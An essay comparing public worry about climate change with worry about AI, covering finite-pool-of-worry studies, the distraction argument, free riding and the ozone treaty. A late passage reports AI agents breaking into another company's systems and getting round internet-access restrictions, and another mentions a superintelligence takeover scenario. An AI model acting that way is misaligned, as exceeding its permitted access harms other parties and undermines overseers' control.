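Evensen and colleagues acknowledge that these questions measure what people believed more than how they felt. The fourteen months between the surveys also included school strikes, the Extinction Rebellion protests and the Australian wildfires, any of which might have raised concern about the climate while the pandemic was lowering it. The researchers checked whether people who had heard of these events had changed their views more than people who hadn't, and found no reliable difference. They suggest that since the last recession climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. That may be so, but it makes the idea of a pool of worry harder to test, because any worry that doesn't fall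 can be called permanent.

Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022), in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry'*, asked 7,998 members of a Norwegian panel how worried they were about climate change in January 2020, before the virus had reached the country, and again a year later. Worry fell slightly, from an average of 3.48 to 3.39 on a five-point scale in the full samples for the two years.

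On its own, that fall in climate worry would support the finite pool, but Gregersen and colleagues found no relationship between how much a person's climate worry fell and how much they worried about the virus. The comparison covered 2,065 panel members who had said how much they worried about catching the virus or about a relative catching it. Hardly any Norwegian can have worried about that in January 2020, so their answers roughly measure new worry. If the new worry had pushed out the old, those most afraid of infection should have lost the most worry about the climate. People born since 1980 showed no significant fall in climate worry, though they were about as worried about the virus as most of their elders.

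The Norwegian test is also limited, because few people there were very afraid of infection and the study did not cover lost work or loneliness, which may have troubled them more. Older Norwegians did become a little less worried about the climate, and the pandemic could have caused this through something other than fear of the virus.

Surveys elsewhere found no fall in environmental worry during the pandemic. *Environmental preferences and COVID 19* (2023) used a long-running German household panel and found that Germans became more worried about their health and the economy but no less worried about the environment, and for a time somewhat more. *Climate change worry in the times of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Stefkovics, Ágoston and colleagues, 2024) used two large European surveys and found that climate worry rose in several countries.

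### Fewer posts about the climate

Attention to climate change did fall. In the British tweets that Evensen and colleagues collected, the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% before the pandemic to 0.064% from March to August 2020. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, analysed every link that Americans shared on Facebook between August 2019 and December 2020. Sharing of links about climate change fell by 80% in the spring of 2020, recovered briefly that autumn during record wildfires, and then dropped again.

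Sisco and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry*, measured both attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to Covid-19 and worry about it rose, people paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. A large American sample followed over time gave the same result. In a conference poster, Sisco (2020) summed up the pattern as "worry begets worry" and argued that a crisis can be a good time to propose climate policy.

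The main contrary evidence comes from Twitter. Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh, political scientists at Stony Brook University, studied nearly 19 million tweets about climate change from 2019 to 2021. The yearly total fell from 8 million in 2019 to 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021, even though Twitter was gaining users, according to TBR News Media's *COVID woes reduced the level of climate change concerns, SBU study says*. The decline is evidence about attention, but Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022) reports that the remaining climate tweets also contained less fear and anger when Covid-19 cases and deaths rose. Smirnov and Hsieh took this as a sign that worry had declined too. A follow-up, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), found the same in nearly 24 million tweets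 from 2018 to 2022, after controlling for news coverage, hurricanes, wildfires and the 2020 election. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years.

Climate tweets may have become calmer because different people were writing them. If people who posted about the climate only when alarmed had switched to posting about the virus, a larger share of the remaining climate tweets would have come from journalists and campaigners who post about the climate every week. The average tone would then have changed even if nobody's feelings had. Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same people twice, a year apart, and found almost no change in how serious they thought climate change was. The second survey took place in the middle of the first lockdown, when the Twitter effect was near its strongest. A change in who was tweeting is therefore the more likely explanation, though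 the tweets might also reflect a dip in fear that lasted only days or weeks and that the surveys would have missed.

### Whether worry spreads

Since worry mostly did not fall, some researchers concluded that worry about one risk spreads to others. Much of their evidence has the same weakness as the Argentine correlations, although here the correlations are positive. Gregersen and colleagues found that Norwegians who worried more about the virus also worried slightly more about the climate, with correlations of about 0.2. Anxious people like Ana, who worry more about both, would produce that pattern even if neither worry caused the other.

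The same objection applies to *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025), which studied people living through a war. In autumn 2023, a polling institute in Kyiv asked 2,014 Ukrainians how much the war had changed their lives and how much they worried about experiencing extreme weather linked to climate change in the next three years. Of those who rated the war's impact 10 out of 10, 56% were highly worried about such weather, compared with 44% of those who rated it 5 or below. After adjusting for age, sex and region, Błaszczyk and Dyczek report an odds ratio of 2.35 for high rather than low worry.

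Respondents who rated the war's impact from 6 to 9 were not reliably more worried than the low group. The researchers suggest that only a severe shock makes people alert to other dangers. A more mundane possibility is that some people choose the end of any scale, so someone who answers 10 to one question is more likely to answer "very worried" to the next. The survey took place only once, during a drought, and nobody knows how worried these people were before the invasion. Even so, half the population said the war had changed their lives completely, and about half were still highly worried about the weather. If people had only a small capacity for worry, the war should have left them with little for the weather.

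Ekinci and Van Lange ran an experiment that could have shown the direction of the effect. In May 2021 they had 402 people in Britain read either a text about the threat of Covid-19 or one about the history of doors. The Covid-19 text made readers more anxious, but it neither raised nor lowered their willingness to act for the environment. A second experiment, about willingness to help refugees, also found no effect. People who felt closer to the pandemic did tend to do more for both causes, but this finding came from unplanned, exploratory analyses. After a year of lockdowns, though, the Covid-19 text added little to what readers already knew about the virus.

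The looser version of the finite pool of worry therefore doesn't hold up well as a general rule. It may still apply over short periods, or to people whose worry is already close to its limit, but over months and across whole populations a new fear has not reliably reduced an old one. There is also little proof that worry about one risk increases worry about another. The tests here are all consistent with a finite pool of attention, which is unsurprising because people have limited time and front pages have limited space. Ekinci and Van Lange cite a count in which at least a quarter of front-page online news articles in eleven countries covered Covid-19 between January and October 2020.

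Attention affects which policies people support, even if their worry holds steady. Gregersen and colleagues describe an experiment by Bostrom and colleagues in which people tended to support policies against whichever threat they were thinking about. The American climate polls show a similar split between how much people worry about climate change and how much priority they give it.

### Competition between AI and the climate

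Americans became more uneasy about AI in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and have stayed so, but their worry about the climate rose slightly between 2024 and 2026. These national averages rule out the possibility that AI has displaced much of the public's worry about the climate, unless something else raised that worry by about as much, though they can't show how any one person's worry changed.

Attention is different from worry, and AI could well draw it away from the climate, as the pandemic did. Proving this would take some care, since wars, prices and elections also compete for attention. Rankings of global risks, such as the World Economic Forum's annual one, are no help, because one risk can rise in a ranking only if another falls, even if the people who drew it up have become more worried about every risk on it. The two subjects also overlap, for example in stories about the electricity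 that data centres use.

Other news may crowd out gradual AI risk even more easily than climate change. On Facebook, attention to the climate rose again when forests burned and fell once the fires were out. If staff at a benefits office slowly forget how to work without its software, there is no comparable event to report. On any given day, editors will have something newer to print, and it may well be about AI.

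### The distraction argument

Critics of AI companies make the related charge that talk of human extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. *Nature* argued this in a 2023 editorial, and so have the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a similar view from the UK House of Lords that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

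Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the argument out in steps:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
   - technology executives come to dominate public discussion of AI policy, where they argue for regulating themselves;
   - AI companies turn public discussion towards future risks;
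   - political leaders aim their legislation at future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts from addressing those harms.

Swoboda and colleagues reject most of this. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Investment in generative AI rose to $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, and in tobacco and energy they did so by playing risks down. On the third effect, they point out that Google's chief executive called his company's biased image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, so companies do respond to present harms that hurt their brand. On the fourth, they note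 that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills against deepfakes but vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk.

The Californian example is weaker evidence against the distraction argument than it looks. Newsom objected partly that the bill concentrated on the largest models and overlooked smaller ones that might do as much damage. His objection is close to the distraction argument, so the example shows a politician acting on that argument without showing that it is wrong.

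On the second premise, Swoboda and colleagues reply that attention and resources are not always zero-sum, and that regulating present harms may reduce future ones. They cite evidence that interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches, held steady or grew as talk of extinction increased, and that AI ethics organisations kept their funding. This is the right kind of evidence, but it lacks a comparison, since interest might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible, because a developer who spends effort cleaning biased training data may do nothing about a system escaping control.

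The four effects concern money, access to politicians, the framing of public debate and legislative time, not how worried the public is. A finding about worry can therefore weaken the distraction argument only if public worry drives those things.

### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the part of the argument that does concern the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Each participant read five headlines with short opening texts about either AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New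 York Times* so that the sets would differ in content but not tone.

Participants then judged how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

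If the extinction headlines distracted people, ratings of immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses should have fallen. Instead, AI's perceived capacity to cause these harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment, and by a smaller amount that could be chance in the third. The only result that suggested distraction came from the second experiment, where the headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The p-value, corrected for the large number of hypotheses, was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off. When the third and largest experiment repeated this question, perceived impact rose by 0.11 points, a change indistinguishable from zero.

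People thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they read. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Hoes called extinction "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper, so any bias she had probably favored the opposite result.

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people worry less about AI's present harms. But they could not have detected a loss of attention, because the questionnaire mentioned bias and job losses. People who would not otherwise have thought about biased software had to think about it to answer. Outside a survey, they may keep reading about extinction without being prompted to think about bias. Like the pandemic panels, the experiments tested the finite pool of worry but not the finite pool of attention.

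The participants also weren't the people whose attention is scarcest. An editor with one reporter on AI has to choose what she covers this week. A foundation that spends its whole yearly AI budget on loss-of-control research has nothing left for a group that helps people appeal against automated decisions, and a parliamentary committee has a limited number of days for hearings. In the short run, each of these resources is close to a strict finite pool, with a fixed C. Over a few years the totals can grow, and fear of extinction may have helped them grow, leaving present harms with a smaller share of a larger total. To find out, someone would have to count articles, grants and hearings on each kind of harm before and after an event such as the extinction statement of May 2023, and compare both totals and shares.

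Hoes said in a University of Zurich statement that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

The risk of extinction seems unlikely to distract the public, at least, from other risks, because most people would rather not think about it. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise people partly because people avoid thinking about death and partly because they can't relate the danger to anything in their own lives.

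### One step and then no more

Weber also described single action bias, the tendency to take one protective step against a risk and then stop. This could do harm even if people are able to worry about many risks at once. She explains that worry rises when a person senses danger and falls after the first step, whether or not that step was enough.

Weber named the bias in 1997, after studying farmers who were worried about global warming in the early 1990s. Some had changed how they farmed (for instance, by irrigating), some had changed how they sold (for instance, by fixing a price for the crop in advance), and others had lobbied the government. Hardly any had done more than one, although a combination might have protected them better. In the later Argentine research, farmers who could store grain on their farms were less likely to irrigate (a correlation of −0.52) and less likely to have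 crop insurance (−0.47). Weber also notes that radiologists who found one abnormality on an X-ray often stopped looking and missed others.

A farmer may have good reasons to stop after one step, though. A farmer with a silo needs insurance less, because stored grain can be sold after a bad harvest, when prices are high. A farmer who has paid for either a silo or irrigation may also be unable to afford the other. Stopping is a bias only if the second step would still have been worth its price, and the correlations don't show that. The radiologists do make a clear mistake, because the first tumour doesn't make the second less dangerous. But they were searching for something, not calming a fear, so their mistake is little evidence about Weber's flag.

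Experiments on climate policy are more relevant to governments. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein asked people whether they would support a carbon tax. Some could also choose a much weaker measure, which signed households up for green electricity unless they opted out. Across six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking, offering the weak measure reduced support for the tax. The effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the weak measure would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. This is more consistent with people mistakenly believing that the weak measure would deal with the problem than with any action at all being enough to end their worry.

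One visible AI safety measure could have a similar effect. If a government set an age limit for chatbots, or companies signed a voluntary agreement, voters might conclude that somebody was dealing with AI and lose interest in audits and liability laws. Steve Newman's advice to pursue early victories, even small ones, rests on the opposite assumption, that each success makes the next one easier. Both could be true, since a win may keep campaigners together and give officials a new office to defend while everyone else returns to other concerns.

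Researchers could separate these effects by telling half of a sample that an age limit had just become law and then asking everyone about stricter rules. The carbon tax results may not apply to AI, because people may have no clear idea which AI measures are weak.

Keeping a human involved is the measure most likely to reassure people about gradual AI risk. Suppose the benefits office answers its critics by requiring a clerk to sign every decision. Applicants feel safer, the newspaper that ran the complaints stops covering them, and the minister can point to the signatures. If the queue is long enough, the clerks will soon sign decisions without reading them, and there will be less pressure than before to check whether they could still make those decisions themselves.

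## Causes of weak climate action other than perception

The minister in the benefits office example acts because the public is worried, and stops once the public is calm. Most psychological explanations of the climate record assume that governments behave like this. Put together, they make a four-step argument:

1. Experts warned of climate change early and clearly.
2. Its harms were gradual, statistical and distant, which are the kinds people do not feel.
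3. Concern therefore stayed weak.
4. Policy therefore stayed weak.

The warnings were clear from about 1979, and the evidence on what people feel is mixed. Even if people feel slow harms as faintly as Weber thinks, that would explain sixty years of emissions only if concern was actually weak and policy depended on how concerned people were.

### Whether policy follows concern

People in most countries say they want more climate policy than they have. In 2021 and 2022, the economist Peter Andre and colleagues surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, and 89% wanted their government to do more, the researchers told Evans (2024) for *Why global support for climate action is ‘systematically underestimated’*. Saying so in a survey requires no sacrifice, and the American polls show that few people rank climate first. These results suggest that concern is widespread, though it may be shallow.

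In Britain, climate policy outlasted a fall in public concern. The share of Britons concerned about global warming dropped from 82% in 2005–06 to 60% in the early 2010s, according to Our World in Data's *More people care about climate change than you think* (2024). British emissions still fell by about a quarter during the 2010s, largely because power companies stopped burning coal. Parliament had passed the Climate Change Act, which sets binding limits on emissions, in 2008. High public concern probably helped the act pass, and it stayed in force when concern fell.

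In the United States, climate policy has changed with party control while public concern has stayed nearly the same. Congress passed its largest ever package of climate spending in 2022 without a single Republican vote, and cut much of it in 2025 without a single Democratic one. Americans' worry about climate change shifted by only a few points between the two laws, but control of Congress and the White House passed from Democrats to Republicans.

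Even disasters that people feel strongly may not lead governments to do much. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has spent a career in climate work, points out that neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor Pakistan's floods in 2022 led to change in proportion to the problem. Concern seems to matter most when a law is close to passing, so something other than concern must determine how often laws get that close.

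### Organised doubt

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway described a small group of American scientists who disputed the evidence on tobacco smoke, acid rain, ozone depletion and then global warming. These scientists argued that the science was unsettled and that rules would therefore be premature, and they rarely tried to prove that a product was safe.

Weber and Stern describe the wider campaign against climate action as a social movement led by elites but not centrally run. Some large oil and gas companies and wealthy conservatives paid for it, and conservative think tanks carried out most of it. Its members wanted to protect the fossil fuel industry, objected to federal regulation on principle, or both. They also benefited from American journalists' practice of covering a dispute by quoting two opposing sides. As newspapers cut their science staff,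 fewer reporters had time to find out whether one side's claims deserved coverage.

The oil company Exxon, which became ExxonMobil in 1999, had good forecasts of its own during this period. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications by the company's scientists. It compared 16 temperature projections, made between 1977 and 2003, with the warming that followed. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as those of university and government scientists. Ten of the 16 agreed with the observed trend within the margin of error, and 12 did once the researchers accounted for the actual buildup of greenhouse gases.

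A test like that favours vague forecasts, because outcomes are more likely to fall within wide error bars. Supran and colleagues therefore calculated a skill score, which compares a projection's errors with those of a forecast of no change. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one no better than "no change" scores zero. Exxon's own models averaged 72%. The three projections that James Hansen presented to the Senate in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

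Exxon's scientists had also predicted that human-caused warming would first become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. In 2000 the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science could not yet confirm that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming. In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, was still stressing uncertainty about the main drivers of climate change.

Two of the three researchers have given expert help to plaintiffs suing oil companies, which is a reason to check closely how they coded the documents, though the graphs they used are public. Five of the 12 documents containing Exxon's forecasts were peer-reviewed papers, so its scientists were publishing their findings while its executives told the public something else.

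None of this measures how much difference the doubt made. Weber and Stern write that the denial movement was almost uniquely American until about 2010, judging by where its books were published. Japan had little organised denial, and nearly everyone there accepted that people were causing the warming, but its emissions in 2010 were about as high as in 1990. Organised doubt therefore explains American disbelief better than it explains the world's emissions. American disbelief and global emissions are still connected, because the United States was the largest emitter for most of that time and its refusal to join the Kyoto Protocol gave other governments an excuse for weak action.

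### Who pays for a cut and who gains

Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere, so a country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost but shares the benefit with everyone else. Economists argue that this can explain weak climate action even if nobody is deceived or mistaken about the risk.

*Country-level social cost of carbon* estimates that an extra tonne of carbon dioxide causes $417 of damage worldwide, with a likely range of $177 to $805. The United States would suffer about 12% of that damage, according to Inside Climate News' *Climate Change Will Cost U.S. More in Economic Damage*. If an American power company spends $100 to avoid emitting a tonne, it prevents $417 of damage worldwide but only about $50 domestically, so a cut that benefits the world overall is a net loss for the United States.

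Imagine a world of eight equal countries, each of which suffers an eighth of the damage, or about $52 per tonne, and can cut one tonne for $100. The table shows how your country fares.

| | The other seven cut | The other seven do not |
|---|---|---|
| Your country cuts | +$317 | −$48 |
| Your country does not | +$365 | $0 |

Each of the eight countries is $48 better off not cutting emissions, whatever the others do. So none of them cuts and they all end up with nothing, when each could have had $317 if all had cut. These incentives would be the same even if citizens fully understood the danger and were terrified of it.

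The size of the problem depends on how much a country's emissions harm the country itself. In *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?*, Bilal and Känzig (2025) estimate this harm at $226 per tonne for the United States. The usual method, which looks at how local temperatures affect output, gives $22. They looked instead at swings in global temperature, which bring more heatwaves, droughts and storms. At $226, the $100 cut pays for itself even if no other country acts, and they calculate that the United States would profit from decarbonising 86% of its economy on its own. With the usual damage estimate, that share falls to 30%, most of which would be profitable even if warming did no harm.

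Bilal and Känzig advise caution because their error margins are wide. Their model also implies that 2°C of warming between 2024 and 2100 would leave American output 51% lower than it would otherwise have been, a far larger loss than most estimates. If they are even roughly right, though, free riding does not explain weak action by the largest economies. In that case, their governments failed to take action that would have saved their own countries more than it cost, and the reasons must be domestic.

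Simple self-interest doesn't explain the historical record very well either. *US, India and Saudi Arabia could be biggest climate losers*, a Physics World article on the $417 estimate, quotes the researchers as observing that northern Europe and Canada lead on climate policy although a little warming might benefit them, while the United States and India lag although they have a great deal to lose.

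Aklin and Mildenberger (2018), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, go further and argue that the evidence for free riding is weak. In their view, the real conflict is within each country, between those who would lose from climate policy, such as coal companies, and those who would gain. In a published reply, *Comment*, Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) pick out two predictions that Aklin and Mildenberger attribute to the free-rider theory: that governments match each other's policies, and that they do nothing without a treaty to restrain free riders. Neither prediction holds in the eight-country example. The $48 is the same whether or not the others cut, so a country has no reason to match them, and it would still make any cut that cost it less than $52. Evidence that governments act alone therefore does not refute the free-rider theory, and both explanations may be true.

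### Party identity

Climate change was not always a partisan subject in the United States. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised during his 1988 campaign to fight the greenhouse effect, and he signed the UN climate convention in 1992. The sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright found in Gallup's polls that in 1997 about half of each party's voters thought the effects of global warming had begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about two-fifths of Republicans did.

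Weber and Stern attribute the partisan gap on climate change to the different values each side appealed to. Opponents of climate policy spoke of individual freedom and the cost of regulation, which conservatives care about. Environmental groups spoke of shared welfare and responsibility for others, which appealed more to liberals. News outlets then gave each audience the version that suited it. The gap was widest among people who considered themselves well informed, the opposite of what one would expect if a lack of information were the cause.

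A single word can bring out the division. In an experiment that Weber and Stern cite, 65% of Republicans were willing to pay a fee on airline tickets to reduce carbon dioxide emissions when it was called a carbon offset, and 27% when it was called a carbon tax. Some of them may dislike taxes, whatever the money is for. But the fee and the warming were the same in both versions, so the difference cannot come from how distant or frightening climate change seemed.

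Party identity explains much of who worries about climate change and why federal policy reverses after elections, but it does not explain weak American action in the 1990s. In July 1997, when the two parties' voters still gave similar answers to questions about climate change, the Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that did not also set new emissions limits for developing countries. The senators were concerned about how the burden would be divided among countries (see the table of eight countries).

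### Misjudged support

Andre and colleagues also asked people whether they would give 1% of their monthly income to fight global warming, and what share of their fellow citizens they thought would. Across the 125 countries, 69% said they would, but the average guess was 43%. In 110 countries, most people thought fewer than half of their fellow citizens would give. Andre and colleagues regard this underestimate as a serious obstacle, because people tend to contribute to a common cause when they believe others do too.

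Americans also underestimate each other's support for climate policy. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, asked 6,119 people to estimate how many Americans supported measures such as a carbon tax or building wind and solar power on public land. The average estimates ranged from 37% to 43%, while actual support ranged from 66% to 80%. Republicans guessed lower than Democrats, but even Democrats put support below half.

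Some of the gap may come from how people guess percentages. The American estimates clustered around 25% and 50%, and people generally guess too low when a proportion is large. Many Americans are also right to think that most of their country would refuse to give money. Our World in Data reports that 48% of people in the United States and in Britain said they would give 1% of their income, and the share who would actually pay is presumably lower, since promising money in a survey is easier than paying it.

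If false pessimism about other people's views held people back from climate action, correcting it should make them more willing to act. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler et al., 2025) tested this with 3,653 people in 11 countries. Participants underestimated how many of their compatriots believed that people contribute to climate change, by between 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil. Telling them the real figure had almost no effect. It may have made them slightly more willing to voice their opinion, but the estimate is also compatible with no change.

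One message in an online survey is a weak way to correct an impression that someone has held for years. The message also went to ordinary people, and the mistaken impression may do more harm in a legislature. Sparkman and colleagues cite a study in which many congressional staff underestimated support in their own district for limits on carbon pollution. A politician who wrongly expects voters to punish a climate law has a reason to oppose it, even if those voters are very worried about climate change.

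### The ozone treaty

The perception argument implies that governments would neglect ozone depletion too. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy some of the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The gases were invisible, the damage would take decades, and doctors would be unable to tell the skin cancers it caused from those people would have had anyway. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

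Americans began buying fewer spray cans, and the government banned CFCs in most of them in 1978. In September 1987 two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to cutting CFCs by half before the end of the century. They later agreed to phase CFCs out completely.

Fear was surely part of the difference, since people dread cancer and anyone can get skin cancer. The danger also became easier to picture in 1985, when British scientists reported a steep loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring, soon known as the ozone hole. But Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the hole had little influence on the talks, because scientists had not yet shown that CFCs caused it. They showed this only around the time the treaty was signed. The hole therefore better explains why governments later strengthened the treaty than why they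 agreed to it in the first place.

The interests also differed. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter. DuPont had disputed the science for years, but in 1986 it came out in favour of international limits. By then it had reason to expect that it could sell the replacements. They weren't ready for mass sale in 1987, so the treaty partly created the market for them. Consumers could adapt even more easily, for example by switching from a spray deodorant to a stick.

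The cost of cutting CFCs was tiny compared with the benefit. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites US government estimates from the time that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had cut CFCs alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion, more than sixty times the cost. The value placed on each death is debatable, but a ratio that large is hard to dispute. In the eight-country table, this would be like a cut costing $1 instead of $100.

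So governments may still deal with a harm that is gradual, invisible and statistical. Because fear, cost and the number of producers all differed between ozone and climate, this comparison alone doesn't show how much each mattered. However, Weber and Stern describe research which found that many people confused climate change with the loss of ozone when climate change first became a political issue. If voters could hardly tell the two problems apart, their feelings about them are unlikely to explain why governments solved one and not the other.

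### How campaigns use perception

A defender of Weber's account can reply that interests and perception work together, as Weber and Stern themselves argue. The campaign against climate science presented warming as natural, familiar, mild and unlikely, all qualities that make a hazard feel safe. It also denied that humans were responsible, which removed the sense of obligation that might have moved people to act. People would have been harder to convince if they could have seen the damage for themselves. In most of the United States, ordinary variations in the weather hid the trend, so people had to rely on the news.

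That account of how the doubt spread is convincing. It implies that doubt should hinder action more on slow, hidden harms than on sudden, visible ones, and a comparison of many hazards could test this. Tobacco fits, since its harm takes decades. Ozone fits less well, because the CFC industry tried the same arguments and gave them up when its interests changed.

Even if perception makes such campaigns possible, emissions cuts become cheaper when technology does, not when people feel the danger. *Notes from the other existential risk* attributes much of the move away from the worst warming scenarios to the growth of clean energy in China, which makes over 80% of the world's solar panels. Those panels sell in places where people are not especially worried about the climate.

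### AI companies that warn of their own product

As Steve Newman noted, many AI developers admit that their product is dangerous, which few people in the fossil fuel industry did. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Exxon's internal warnings about climate change became public only when journalists found them in 2015. AI company staff have also spoken out much sooner. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about the risks without retaliation.

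A company can believe in a risk and still add to it. Chatonsky (2026) notes in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* that Sam Altman signed the 2023 statement while running OpenAI, the company that was pushing hardest at the frontier. *Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had also lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state rules on AI. Some of this may be honest disagreement about which rules would work. Reuters reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation in September 2026.

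Competition between AI developers is much like the table of eight countries. A company that pauses development to make its models safer alone loses time and customers, and if its rivals carry on, the public gets only part of the safety benefit. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that in February 2026 the company rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

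Companies have stopped some work on their own, however. OpenAI halted part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, according to its own account in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another OpenAI agent got round restrictions on its internet access, the company announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models, the Associated Press reported. It also shelved a model planned for October. Nothing obliged OpenAI to do this, but it had private reasons, since a company whose software breaks into other people's computers can expect lawsuits and investigations. In the terms of the example, its own share of the damage had become large enough to make stopping worthwhile.

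*Notes from the other existential risk* suggests that AI may be the easier problem because it has a handful of leading developers, while the climate has billions of emitters. AI resembles CFCs in having few major producers, but DuPont could sell its customers another gas that did the same job. An AI developer whose product is greater capability has no obvious substitute for it. The essay adds that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. This understates the benefits of fossil fuels, which heated homes and ran hospitals, but AI companies can promise voters more.

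The small number of developers also helps mainly with sudden AI risk. Gradual AI risk depends as well on the thousands of offices, banks and ministries that decide how much work to hand over to AI, and their position is like that of emitters in climate change. Each one gets shorter queues immediately, while part of the harm falls on others, because an office whose software fails can borrow trained clerks only if another office still has them.

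### Voluntary promises and binding law

Chatonsky, who invests in and advises AI companies, argues that the world takes climate change seriously but AI hardly at all. He contrasts the IPCC, the Paris Agreement and compulsory climate reporting by companies with a few underfunded AI safety institutes and voluntary promises. The comparison of institutions is fair, but it is less convincing as a measure of action, since emissions are still about as high as they have ever been despite those climate institutions.

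The main American AI agreement is also voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord under which the companies are to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board safety committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". No court can enforce it, so a company that breaks it risks little more than embarrassment.

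The EU and some American states have binding laws on AI risk. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, and it protects employees who report dangers. A similar law in New York takes effect in January 2027. Both state laws cover catastrophes caused by the most powerful models, so they largely leave out harm that builds up through ordinary use.

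The European act does cover some ordinary uses. It classes software that helps decide who receives public benefits as high-risk, and requires that people be able to understand and overrule it. Those rules were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force a month earlier postponed them to December 2027, according to the *National Law Review*. The delay resembles the town that resolved to build a sea wall and changed its mind when the bill came due, although companies had also lobbied for more time and the technical standards were late. Once the rules apply, a benefits office will need someone who can overrule the software, but it will not have to show that its clerks could handle the caseload without it.

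## How fast AI harms may arrive

The EU's sixteen-month postponement matters more if AI and its uses change a lot in that time. The planet warms by a few hundredths of a degree in sixteen months. Over the same period, at recent rates, the best AI models become able to complete software tasks about sixteen times longer, and the share of American firms using AI rises by about eight percentage points. The comparison with climate change depends on AI harm also building up over years, and people who study AI disagree about whether it will.

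### One catastrophe or many small failures

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. On the *decisive* hypothesis, the catastrophe is one abrupt event, typically a superintelligent system taking over whatever it needs to achieve a badly chosen goal. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions that weaken economies, governments and public trust, until a shock that society would once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to the build-up of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total can do irreversible damage.

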